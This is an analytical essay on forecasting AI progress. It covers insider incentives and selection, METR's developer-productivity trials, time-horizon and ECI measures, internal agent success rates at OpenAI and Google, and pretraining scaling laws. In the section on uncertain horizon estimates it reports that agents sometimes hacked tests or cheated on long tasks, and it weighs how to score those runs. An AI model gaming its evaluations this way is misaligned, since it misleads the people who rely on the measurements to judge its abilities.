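### Money, careers and who joins a laboratory

Investors pay more for shares in AI laboratories when they expect rapid progress, which benefits both the laboratories and employees who own shares. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic opened its data to METR while preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Insiders can be sincere and still be biased, because people find it easier to believe a forecast that would make them rich, and colleagues with the same interest are unlikely to talk them out of it.

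An incentive makes a statement less informative without making it false. Suppose an executive would announce rapid progress 95% of the time when it is real and 90% of the time when it isn't. A listener who thought rapid progress was 50% likely should move to only about 51% after the announcement. If the executive announced a slowdown, the listener should drop to about 33%, because people in that job say this much less often. The computer scientist Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, advised readers to turn their attention away from technology leaders' "increasingly hyperbolic claims", at least for now. Ignoring the executives would be fair under the assumptions above, but a reader who did so would stay at 50% and would need separate evidence to conclude that progress will be slow.

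A company may exaggerate its progress when it wants investment and play it down when regulators ask about danger, so it isn't always obvious which forecast serves its interests. The call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down seems to go against his interests, but it also signals to investors that his products are powerful. Critics have interests too. The page on which Narayanan and his co-authors warn about industry hype begins with an advertisement for the book *AI Snake Oil*, and a writer known for scepticism risks embarrassment by changing sides.

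Selection could lead insiders and outsiders to different forecasts even if nobody had an incentive to favor either view. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new researchers with identical information, half expect rapid progress. If 20% of these believers and 5% of the doubters join a laboratory, it hires 100 believers and 25 doubters. Its staff are then 80% believers, compared with 46% of the researchers who stayed outside. This difference comes from who joined, not from anything the staff learned there. Broad agreement inside a laboratory is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A doubter who joins and changes their mind after seeing the data is much better evidence, provided that the pay and the company of believers didn't cause the change.

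### How well people judge AI's help with their own work

People also form expectations by using AI at work, and METR has tested how reliable their impressions are. Between February and June 2025, it ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the developers chose 246 real tasks, most of them an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

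Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the developers expected AI to speed them up by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had sped them up by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

The result stands up to the obvious objections. Developers used AI in 84% of the screen recordings of tasks that allowed it. The slowdown didn't fade as the novelty wore off, as it should have if they had been working extra hard without AI to beat the machine. Only 13 tasks went unfinished, split about evenly between those that allowed AI and those that didn't. The slowdown is less certain than the developers' misjudgement of it, because its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told Davison that it doesn't fully explain why the developers misjudged the effect.

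In November 2025, some heavy users of AI at Anthropic reported a median speed-up of 2 times. In a discussion started by the forum user wunan, one commenter cited METR's trial as a reason not to believe it. The trial does suggest that such reports are too high, but not by enough to eliminate the speed-up. Developers in the trial thought they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed and were actually working at about 0.84 times, or 70% of what they believed. Applying the same discount to a reported 2 leaves 1.4. This estimate is crude, because nobody knows whether people misjudge newer tools by the same proportion. METR (2025) called its result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one specific setting.

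METR's next experiment, which began in August 2025, produced results more favourable to AI (METR, 2026). It included 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include no effect.

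METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Some ran AI agents in the background while doing something else, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

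In an independent re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimates that AI sped up work by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. So the developers had some sense of where AI would help, and the tasks they held back may well have had even larger gains.

Self-reports are much higher than any of these measurements. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR attributes the gap to people using AI for extra tasks that matter less. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, without bringing the project much closer to completion.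 Respondents also recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when METR's trial found a slowdown. The trial had different participants, but the mismatch is a reason to treat self-reports with caution. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. If so, they may have overcorrected.

Lab insiders have the best tools and report the biggest gains. The news site The Decoder reports that 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate of a 4-fold gain in March 2026, which the company considered somewhat too high. By October, users of its best internal model were reporting a 12-fold gain on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff had answered quick polls on Slack and because one person's speed isn't the whole company's. It estimated a gain of about 2-fold for the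 company as a whole.

Code output is a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before. That assumption is doubtful, since Anthropic rated Claude's code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

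### Do insiders deserve extra trust?

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in December 2024 that they don't. Reports had just appeared that several laboratories were having trouble with their next models, and industry leaders who had promised years of further scaling changed their story within weeks. For Narayanan and colleagues, this showed that the leaders had been guessing like everyone else. They made four arguments:

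- Insiders' private information puts them at most a few months ahead, which matters little for a three-year forecast.
- Universities have as much AI expertise as companies, and extending a trend takes little expertise anyway.
- When whistleblowers finally came forward, their claims about the models' dangers turned out to rest mostly on the same speculation as everyone else's.
- Insiders have a commercial interest in what they say. Ilya Sutskever praised scaling while OpenAI needed money for it, and began to stress its limits once he ran a start-up with far less capital.

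On 19 December, shortly after the essay appeared, Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, called it the most insightful piece on AI he had seen in a long time. The next day OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, according to Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* People at OpenAI presumably knew about o3 before the announcement. But the essay had anticipated the direction of progress from public information alone, predicting rapid short-term gains from letting models reason for longer.

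Insiders still have a lead of roughly a few months, judging by Anthropic's unreleased models in 2026. Outsiders soon catch up if insiders learn only that the next model is somewhat better, but even a lead this short can matter if insiders learn that the rate of progress has changed, because the difference compounds. Over three years, something that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold, while something that doubles every four months grows 512-fold. Insiders who notice such a change early have good reason to forecast something very different. Outsiders can make the same correction once the models are released, so the case for deferring to insiders is strongest just after a change in pace and weakens within months.

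The argument about whistleblowers has held up less well. By late 2026, Anthropic had evidence about its own acceleration that outsiders lacked, including most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sarma and colleagues also warn that outsiders' estimates of how far AI has automated research, which rely on indirect signals, will be much less reliable than the laboratories' own monitoring.

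Narayanan and colleagues claim that universities have as much expertise as companies but offer no evidence, and a reader on their site, AI as Normal Technology, asked what the claim was based on. They are more convincing when they argue that spotting trends takes little expertise and that people shouldn't defer to insiders about AI's effects on society. Those effects depend on customers, laws and employers, which insiders don't see any sooner than anyone else.

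### What to discount in each group's forecasts

The most useful correction to company leaders' forecasts is to expect later dates. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and suggests that when leaders say something will happen in six months, readers should expect it in six to 18. Such delays are consistent with leaders knowing the technical direction but being too hopeful about the last steps. The correction may not work for distant dates, because 18 months of results can't show whether a four-year forecast should become four to 12 years. Leaders' claims about how productive their staff have become deserve more skepticism than their benchmark results, which outsiders can often check after release.

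If a superforecaster or outside expert made a forecast before the latest models, or based it on an outdated score, it needs updating before anyone compares it with an insider's. It also helps to check whether the forecaster added percentage points to a low score, and whether a low probability came from evidence about AI or only from the history of other technologies. Outsiders' caution about laws, customers and the wider economy deserves more weight, because the history of other technologies is more relevant there and insiders have little private information.

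Members of the public know best how AI performs in their own work. A nurse who finds that a chatbot saves her no time has learned something about its usefulness in nursing, but very little about how fast models are improving at mathematics or AI research.

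## How the pace is measured and what the measures leave out

Most of the trend lines in this dispute come from two measures. METR's time horizon measures the length of task a model can complete, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before, but they rely mostly on tasks with clear right answers. Recent internal figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that AI does much worse on the messier work people give it.

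### How METR turns test results into hours

Human working time puts very different tasks on a common scale, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. For its original study, METR combined three sets of tasks because no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. The shortest are 66 fragments of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The longest include research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

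METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, these workers earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. If three people out of five finish, in two, four and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long (the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8). The calculation leaves out the two who failed, so a task that many skilled people fail can look shorter than it really is.

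AI models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit. Human time predicts their success well, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports, apparently because agents have more trouble stringing many steps together than with any single step. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which amounts to this formula:

odds of success = (h / t)^k

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an imaginary model with *h* = 2 hours and *k* = 1, the odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length.

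| Task length | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Success rate | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

This model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Both figures measure how long the tasks take humans, regardless of how long the model takes.

Real curves can be much flatter. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Todd gives a time horizon of about 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. That implies a *k* of about 0.53, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only about 30%. On a curve this flat, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot.

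The gap between 14 hours and one hour also underlies a common complaint. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that the biggest problem with these systems is reliability. He's right that the headline figure is a poor guide to reliability. Extending Opus 4.6's curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about eight seconds. That number can't be taken literally, because one or two faulty tasks can ruin an estimate at 99%, but it shows how much the choice of threshold matters.

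### From two seconds to a working week

Most of the horizons below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by a METR researcher, and the figure for Mythos comes from Marcus. The newest figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays The Information's reporting on METR's 20 November 2026 update.

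| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

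METR changed its tasks along the way, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. (Its estimate for Opus 4.6 alone has been both 14.5 and 12 hours.)

People quote very different doubling times for this series, mostly because they include different models. Between GPT-2 and GPT-5, the horizon grew 5,400-fold in about 78 months. That is 12.4 doublings, or one every 6.3 months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, it grew from three hours to about 40 hours in 13 months, which is 3.7 doublings, or one every 3.5 months. Faisal reports a current doubling time of 3.6 months.

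The speed-up also appears over shorter periods. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time at four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for models from 2025 alone. METR's own figure for the newest models was 89 days.

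A horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, eightfold if every four months, and 17-fold if every 89 days. A short fitting window reveals a change of pace sooner, but it contains so few models that one odd result can noticeably change the fitted trend. Four months is probably the safest estimate for 2024 to 2026, since it uses more models than the 89-day figure and fits the later readings.

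The measured pace can also depend on the success threshold. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed in early 2026 that the 80% horizon had returned to its older, slower trend after o3 while the 50% horizon rose sharply, though the two had previously moved together. Some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates. Mythos then reached about four hours at 80%, roughly four times the figure for Opus 4.6, so the lag may have been temporary.

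### Why the newest values are the least certain

Ordinary benchmarks stop measuring progress when models get nearly every question right, which researchers call *saturation*. Lee describes this happening to MMLU, a test of general knowledge in subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%.

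METR's measure has no maximum score, but it saturates when too few tasks are hard enough for a model. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, the longest of which took people about 30 hours, so few tasks remained to establish its upper limit. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

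Long tasks are also scarce, and Cotra notes that METR has more often guessed than measured how long they take humans. Timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, and Lee doubts that many good programmers would give up weeks of their time for it. For these reasons, METR called anything above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it was using in spring 2026.

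Cheating adds further uncertainty. METR found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the test or cheated in another way. Suppose a model passes six out of ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours, but cheats on two of the six. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.6's, the treatment of those two runs changes the 50% horizon about fivefold:

- If METR counts them as successes, the success rate is 60% and the horizon is about 35 hours.
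- If it leaves them out, the success rate is four in eight and the horizon is 16 hours.
- If it counts them as failures, the success rate is 40% and the horizon is about 7 hours.

When a model cheats on a task, counting the run as a success credits it with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to finish without cheating. Publishing the results scored both ways makes the most sense.

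METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models and adds much longer tasks. That should make a figure of 40 hours more meaningful than it would have been in spring. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as *estimated* to take people far longer, so the human times probably still involve a good deal of guesswork. According to the update's full title, capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

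### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The ECI tries to get round saturation by linking many tests together. Todd counts 37 benchmarks in it. Epoch AI's method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the two:

log-odds of the score = slope × (capability − difficulty)

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose model A gets 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, while model B is tested only on the hard one and gets 50%. The fit will rate B above A and imply that B would do very well on the easy test. Models from different years can therefore share a scale even if they were never given the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for degrees Celsius, so only differences between scores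 on this scale are meaningful.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and its later estimates of the new rate range from 14 to 15 points a year. OpenAI tracks the frontier with its own version of the index and finds a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The higher figure may reflect a mild acceleration, or it may come from the different starting date and version of the index. thezvi reports that Anthropic's internal index shows a clearer acceleration, to between 1.5 and 2.8 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval).

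Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, describes a rule of thumb that among the models METR tested, each five-point rise in the ECI went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, that means one doubling every four months. Before April 2024 the index rose by about 8 points a year, which converts to one doubling every seven and a half months. Both results are close to METR's own, but much of this agreement is built in, because the rule comes from lining up the ECI with METR's horizons. The ECI's speedup is stronger evidence for METR's trend, because the index covers many tests besides METR's.

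Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 135 on the ECI is as big an improvement as a rise from 160 to 165. If he's right, the index can show that one model is better than another but can't show that progress is steady, because that would require equal units. Time horizons have the same problem. Hours are equal units of time, but going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be a much bigger or smaller advance than going from one-month to two-month tasks.

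### How a small change in the rate changes a long forecast

Forecasters who convert ECI points into horizons also have to assume a rate, and over several years that assumption largely determines the forecast. The table starts from Mythos's 80% horizon of four hours and applies the five-point rule for three years.

| ECI points a year | Doublings in three years | Growth | 80% horizon after three years |
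|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 4.5 | 23-fold | 90 hours, or just over two working weeks |
| 15 | 9 | 512-fold | 2,050 hours, or about one working year |
| 30 | 18 | 262,144-fold | 1 million hours, or about 500 working years |

The top row is roughly the pace before 2024, and the middle row is roughly the pace since. Even the smaller difference, between 14 and 16.4 points a year, matters because growth over three years is 340-fold at the lower rate and 920-fold at the higher.

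The rule also can't be relied on when extrapolated this far. METR's data connect ECI scores to 80% horizons of up to about four hours, and they provide no evidence that the relationship holds for horizons as long as a year. If a doubling actually takes six points, three years at 15 points a year would make the horizon 180 times longer, about a third of the growth shown in the table.

The extrapolation could be too low or too high. Todd mentions a common view that the trend should steepen, because a model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should manage several months too. A commenter on his essay had come to doubt this, because a junior programmer who can build a major feature in a few weeks isn't automatically as good as a senior one at guiding a million-line project over several years. Both could be right for tasks of different lengths. The bottom row of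 the table is best read as arithmetic without practical meaning, since no one can time a person on a 500-year task.

### What tidy tasks miss

A time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, and METR's tasks are unusually neat. Its researchers scored each one for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts reports that the tasks in the two harder sets averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found similar trends for its messier and cleaner tasks, but the set included no very messy ones, so this finding can't show whether the trend holds for very messy work.

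In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists several ways in which METR's tasks differ from real jobs, most of which METR had acknowledged. A program scores every answer, no other people or agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. He also argues that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample, and concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

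That goes too far. If METR's testers all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time wouldn't change. At the recent pace, such an error would put the series only about four months ahead. Witkin's criticism is more serious if the error grows with task length, which could well be happening now that METR more often guesses how long the longest tasks take.

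In METR's own results, models' performance depends heavily on the kind of task. On MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original source code, and METR says they can now finish some that would take people weeks. A program can easily check this work. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, who with Narayanan had doubted the value of insiders' forecasts, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised.

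Weak results on judgement don't show that models are improving slowly at it. Second Thoughts compares AI to manufacturing, where the costs of many products fall at steady but different rates. Transistors, for example, have become cheaper much faster than wind turbines. Models may likewise be improving more slowly at judgement than at coding, but METR would need to give several generations of models the same judgement tasks to find out.

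### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

Naam avoids artificial tasks by using figures on what AI does at the companies that build it. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The ECI rule implies horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times longer, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times longer. He estimates that the horizons in the AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times too high.

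His source for OpenAI is a pair of company reports. The newer one, *Research acceleration* (2026), came out on 18 November and gives the rates at which agents completed research tasks unaided. A rough version of METR's method can convert these rates into time horizons. It treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints of their ranges) and fits a logistic curve to the success rates.

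| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last October figure matches Naam's, which is reassuring but partly luck. He raised his estimate above the one in OpenAI's data to allow for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, and the calculation here makes no such allowance. It also extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If success on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. An error of this size is far too small to overturn his conclusion that agents can work reliably without help for far less than nine hours.

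Naam's adjustment weakens his own case, which makes it more credible, but its size matters a lot when the threshold is 80% success. If 15% of the tasks people hand over are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can reach 80%. A benchmark with clean instructions doesn't have this problem. Naam says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

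#### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap comes from whose work is timed. METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the task, while a specialist working in their own field may be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but replies that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. They are, but a tenfold correction would shrink them from 33-fold and 41-fold to 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold. The benchmark figures in his comparison are also extrapolated from the ECI. Using the four hours METR measured for Mythos instead, the gap at OpenAI is 15-fold before correcting for expertise and possibly only 1.5-fold after. This comparison is loose because Mythos is another company's model from an earlier month, but it suggests that much of the gap could come from differences in measurement.

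The selection of tasks is harder to correct for. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work of the same length, the success rates understate how much the agents have improved. Selection could also make the rates higher than they would be on a random sample of research work, because people tend to delegate tasks they think an agent can do.

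The kind of work also matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single time horizon averages over these differences, so it shifts whenever the mix of tasks changes.

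These rates also leave out what agents contribute when people help them. In September, OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report announced an automated "research intern" that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that needs two corrections can still save someone a lot of time, even though OpenAI wouldn't count the task as unaided.

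#### Whether real work is improving more slowly

For long forecasts, the rate of improvement matters more than the current level. If performance on real tasks improved as fast as performance on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap between them would be a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends imply.

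The rates for March and October support him, but only at that threshold. The implied 80% horizon grew by about 30% in seven months, a doubling time of roughly 19 months. The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, a doubling time of about five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. If both rates lasted three years, the 50% horizon would grow about 150-fold and the 80% horizon less than fourfold.

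The two horizons probably can't keep diverging this way for long. In the March figures, doubling a task's length halved the odds of success, but by October it reduced them by only 37%. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones. One likely reason is that they still fail at some kinds of work, however short the task. If so, the 80% horizon could stay low for a while and then jump when a model can do that work. Vague requests would also keep it low, and better models might not help with those.

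Only OpenAI has published a series long enough to show growth. Google's chart covers a single period, and Anthropic hasn't released comparable detail. Naam's claim about the growth rate is therefore based on a few months of data from OpenAI, which changed its method between reports. OpenAI could test the claim by giving each new model the same sample of real research tasks and recording how long researchers who know the work take to do them. For now, the evidence that agents are unreliable on real tasks is much stronger than the evidence that they are improving slowly.

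## What more pretraining still buys

Progress in pretraining is measured by the loss, which needs no human testers and can't run out of hard questions as a benchmark can. Researchers have known since 2020 roughly how the loss falls as a developer uses more compute. In late 2024 many people concluded that pretraining had stopped producing gains, and OpenAI's figures show little change from 2023 to the end of 2025, apart from one very large model. The loss then fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI hasn't shown how much of that fall came from compute and how much from better methods.

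### From compute to loss

To predict the next token, a base model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss on each token of a text is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, 50% gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, written largely at OpenAI by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues and published in 2020, found that average loss fell smoothly as models grew, by about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. The paper advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models bigger. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model more than five times bigger but train it on only about twice as much text.

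That advice turned out to be wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that Kaplan's team extrapolated from the early stages of training runs, which made large models trained briefly look better than they were. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on only one or two tokens of text per parameter.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find a better balance between model size and training data. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter as many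 parameters and four times as much data, and it beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

They also fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, so A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- D is the number of training tokens, so B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited data.
- E is the floor. Several next words are often equally reasonable, so no model can predict text perfectly.
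- A, B, a and b are constants that make the formula fit the training runs.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes about 6ND floating-point operations, because each parameter needs roughly two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to compute the adjustment. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that comes to 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

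The table starts from Chinchilla and multiplies the compute by ten in each row, split equally between size and data.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
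| 1,000× | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.778 |

Only the part of the loss above the floor is reducible. Ten times the compute cuts it by about 30%, from 0.247 to 0.175. Each further tenfold increase removes about 30% of what remains, so every step takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by less (0.072, then 0.051, then 0.036). Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

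The constants were slightly off. For Chinchilla's compute, they give an optimal model of about 32 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the team's own rule of 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and refitted the formula. The new constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366) give 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly the model Hoffmann's team built. They also imply that a tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the reducible loss, up from 30% under the old constants. The practical advice still held after the correction, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found it robust.

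The rule of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but companies also pay to run their models. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that developers often train a small model on far more text than the rule suggests, because a small model is cheap to run. A company can therefore improve its pretraining a great deal but use the gains to lower its running costs, leaving the model's loss almost unchanged.

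### Why the loss doesn't predict abilities

The scaling law promises smooth but diminishing gains in prediction. It doesn't say which abilities will come with them, or when.

A small fall in loss can matter a lot, partly because the loss is an average over every token and most tokens are easy. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a program are hard and determine whether it works. If a model raises the probability it gives each of these from 1% to 10%, it becomes far more useful to a programmer, but its average loss falls by only 0.023. The same fall could also come from slightly better guesses about where programmers put their line breaks, which would help them little.

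A model can get better at predicting correct text without scoring higher on a multiple-choice exam, because it earns a point only if it prefers the right answer to all the wrong ones. If the probability of the right answer rises from 5% to 8% while that of a tempting wrong answer rises from 6% to 9%, the model still gets the question wrong. A little more training might then be enough for it to get dozens of such questions right at once.

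Pachocki's OpenAI post presents the loss as the best single guide to progress, but he accepts that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which value. He expects further "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, because important capabilities have appeared before, but he doesn't know what the new ones will be. His forecast gives outsiders little to check, and nobody can use it to predict when AI will be able to run a laboratory or an accounts department.

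A low loss doesn't guarantee that a model is accurate either, a point that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to researchers at Google DeepMind. A model that predicts internet text well will also predict the mistakes people commonly make.

### The slowdown reports of late 2024

On 9 November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Two days later, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as saying the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Bloomberg then reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal hopes and that Anthropic's largest planned model had improved less than its size and cost seemed to justify. Altman replied on X that "there is no wall." In December, Sutskever told a conference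 that pretraining in its current form would end, because the supply of text on the internet was no longer growing fast enough.

These press reports rarely distinguished between two possible problems. The loss might have fallen more slowly than the scaling law predicts, which would have broken a pattern that had held for years. Or it might have fallen as predicted while the model disappointed the people who tried it.

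OpenAI's staff later described the second. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes them discussing the model that Orion became. They said the loss on unseen text remained predictable and that a lower loss still went with greater intelligence. They also said each whole number in the GPT series stood for about 100 times more compute, so a half step such as GPT-4.5 should mean about ten times more.

If so, the disappointment of people who expected another leap as large as GPT-4 was predictable. Using the constants from 2022, a hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the reducible loss and a tenfold increase removes about 30%, so Orion's tenfold increase should have produced a smaller advance than GPT-4's hundredfold one.

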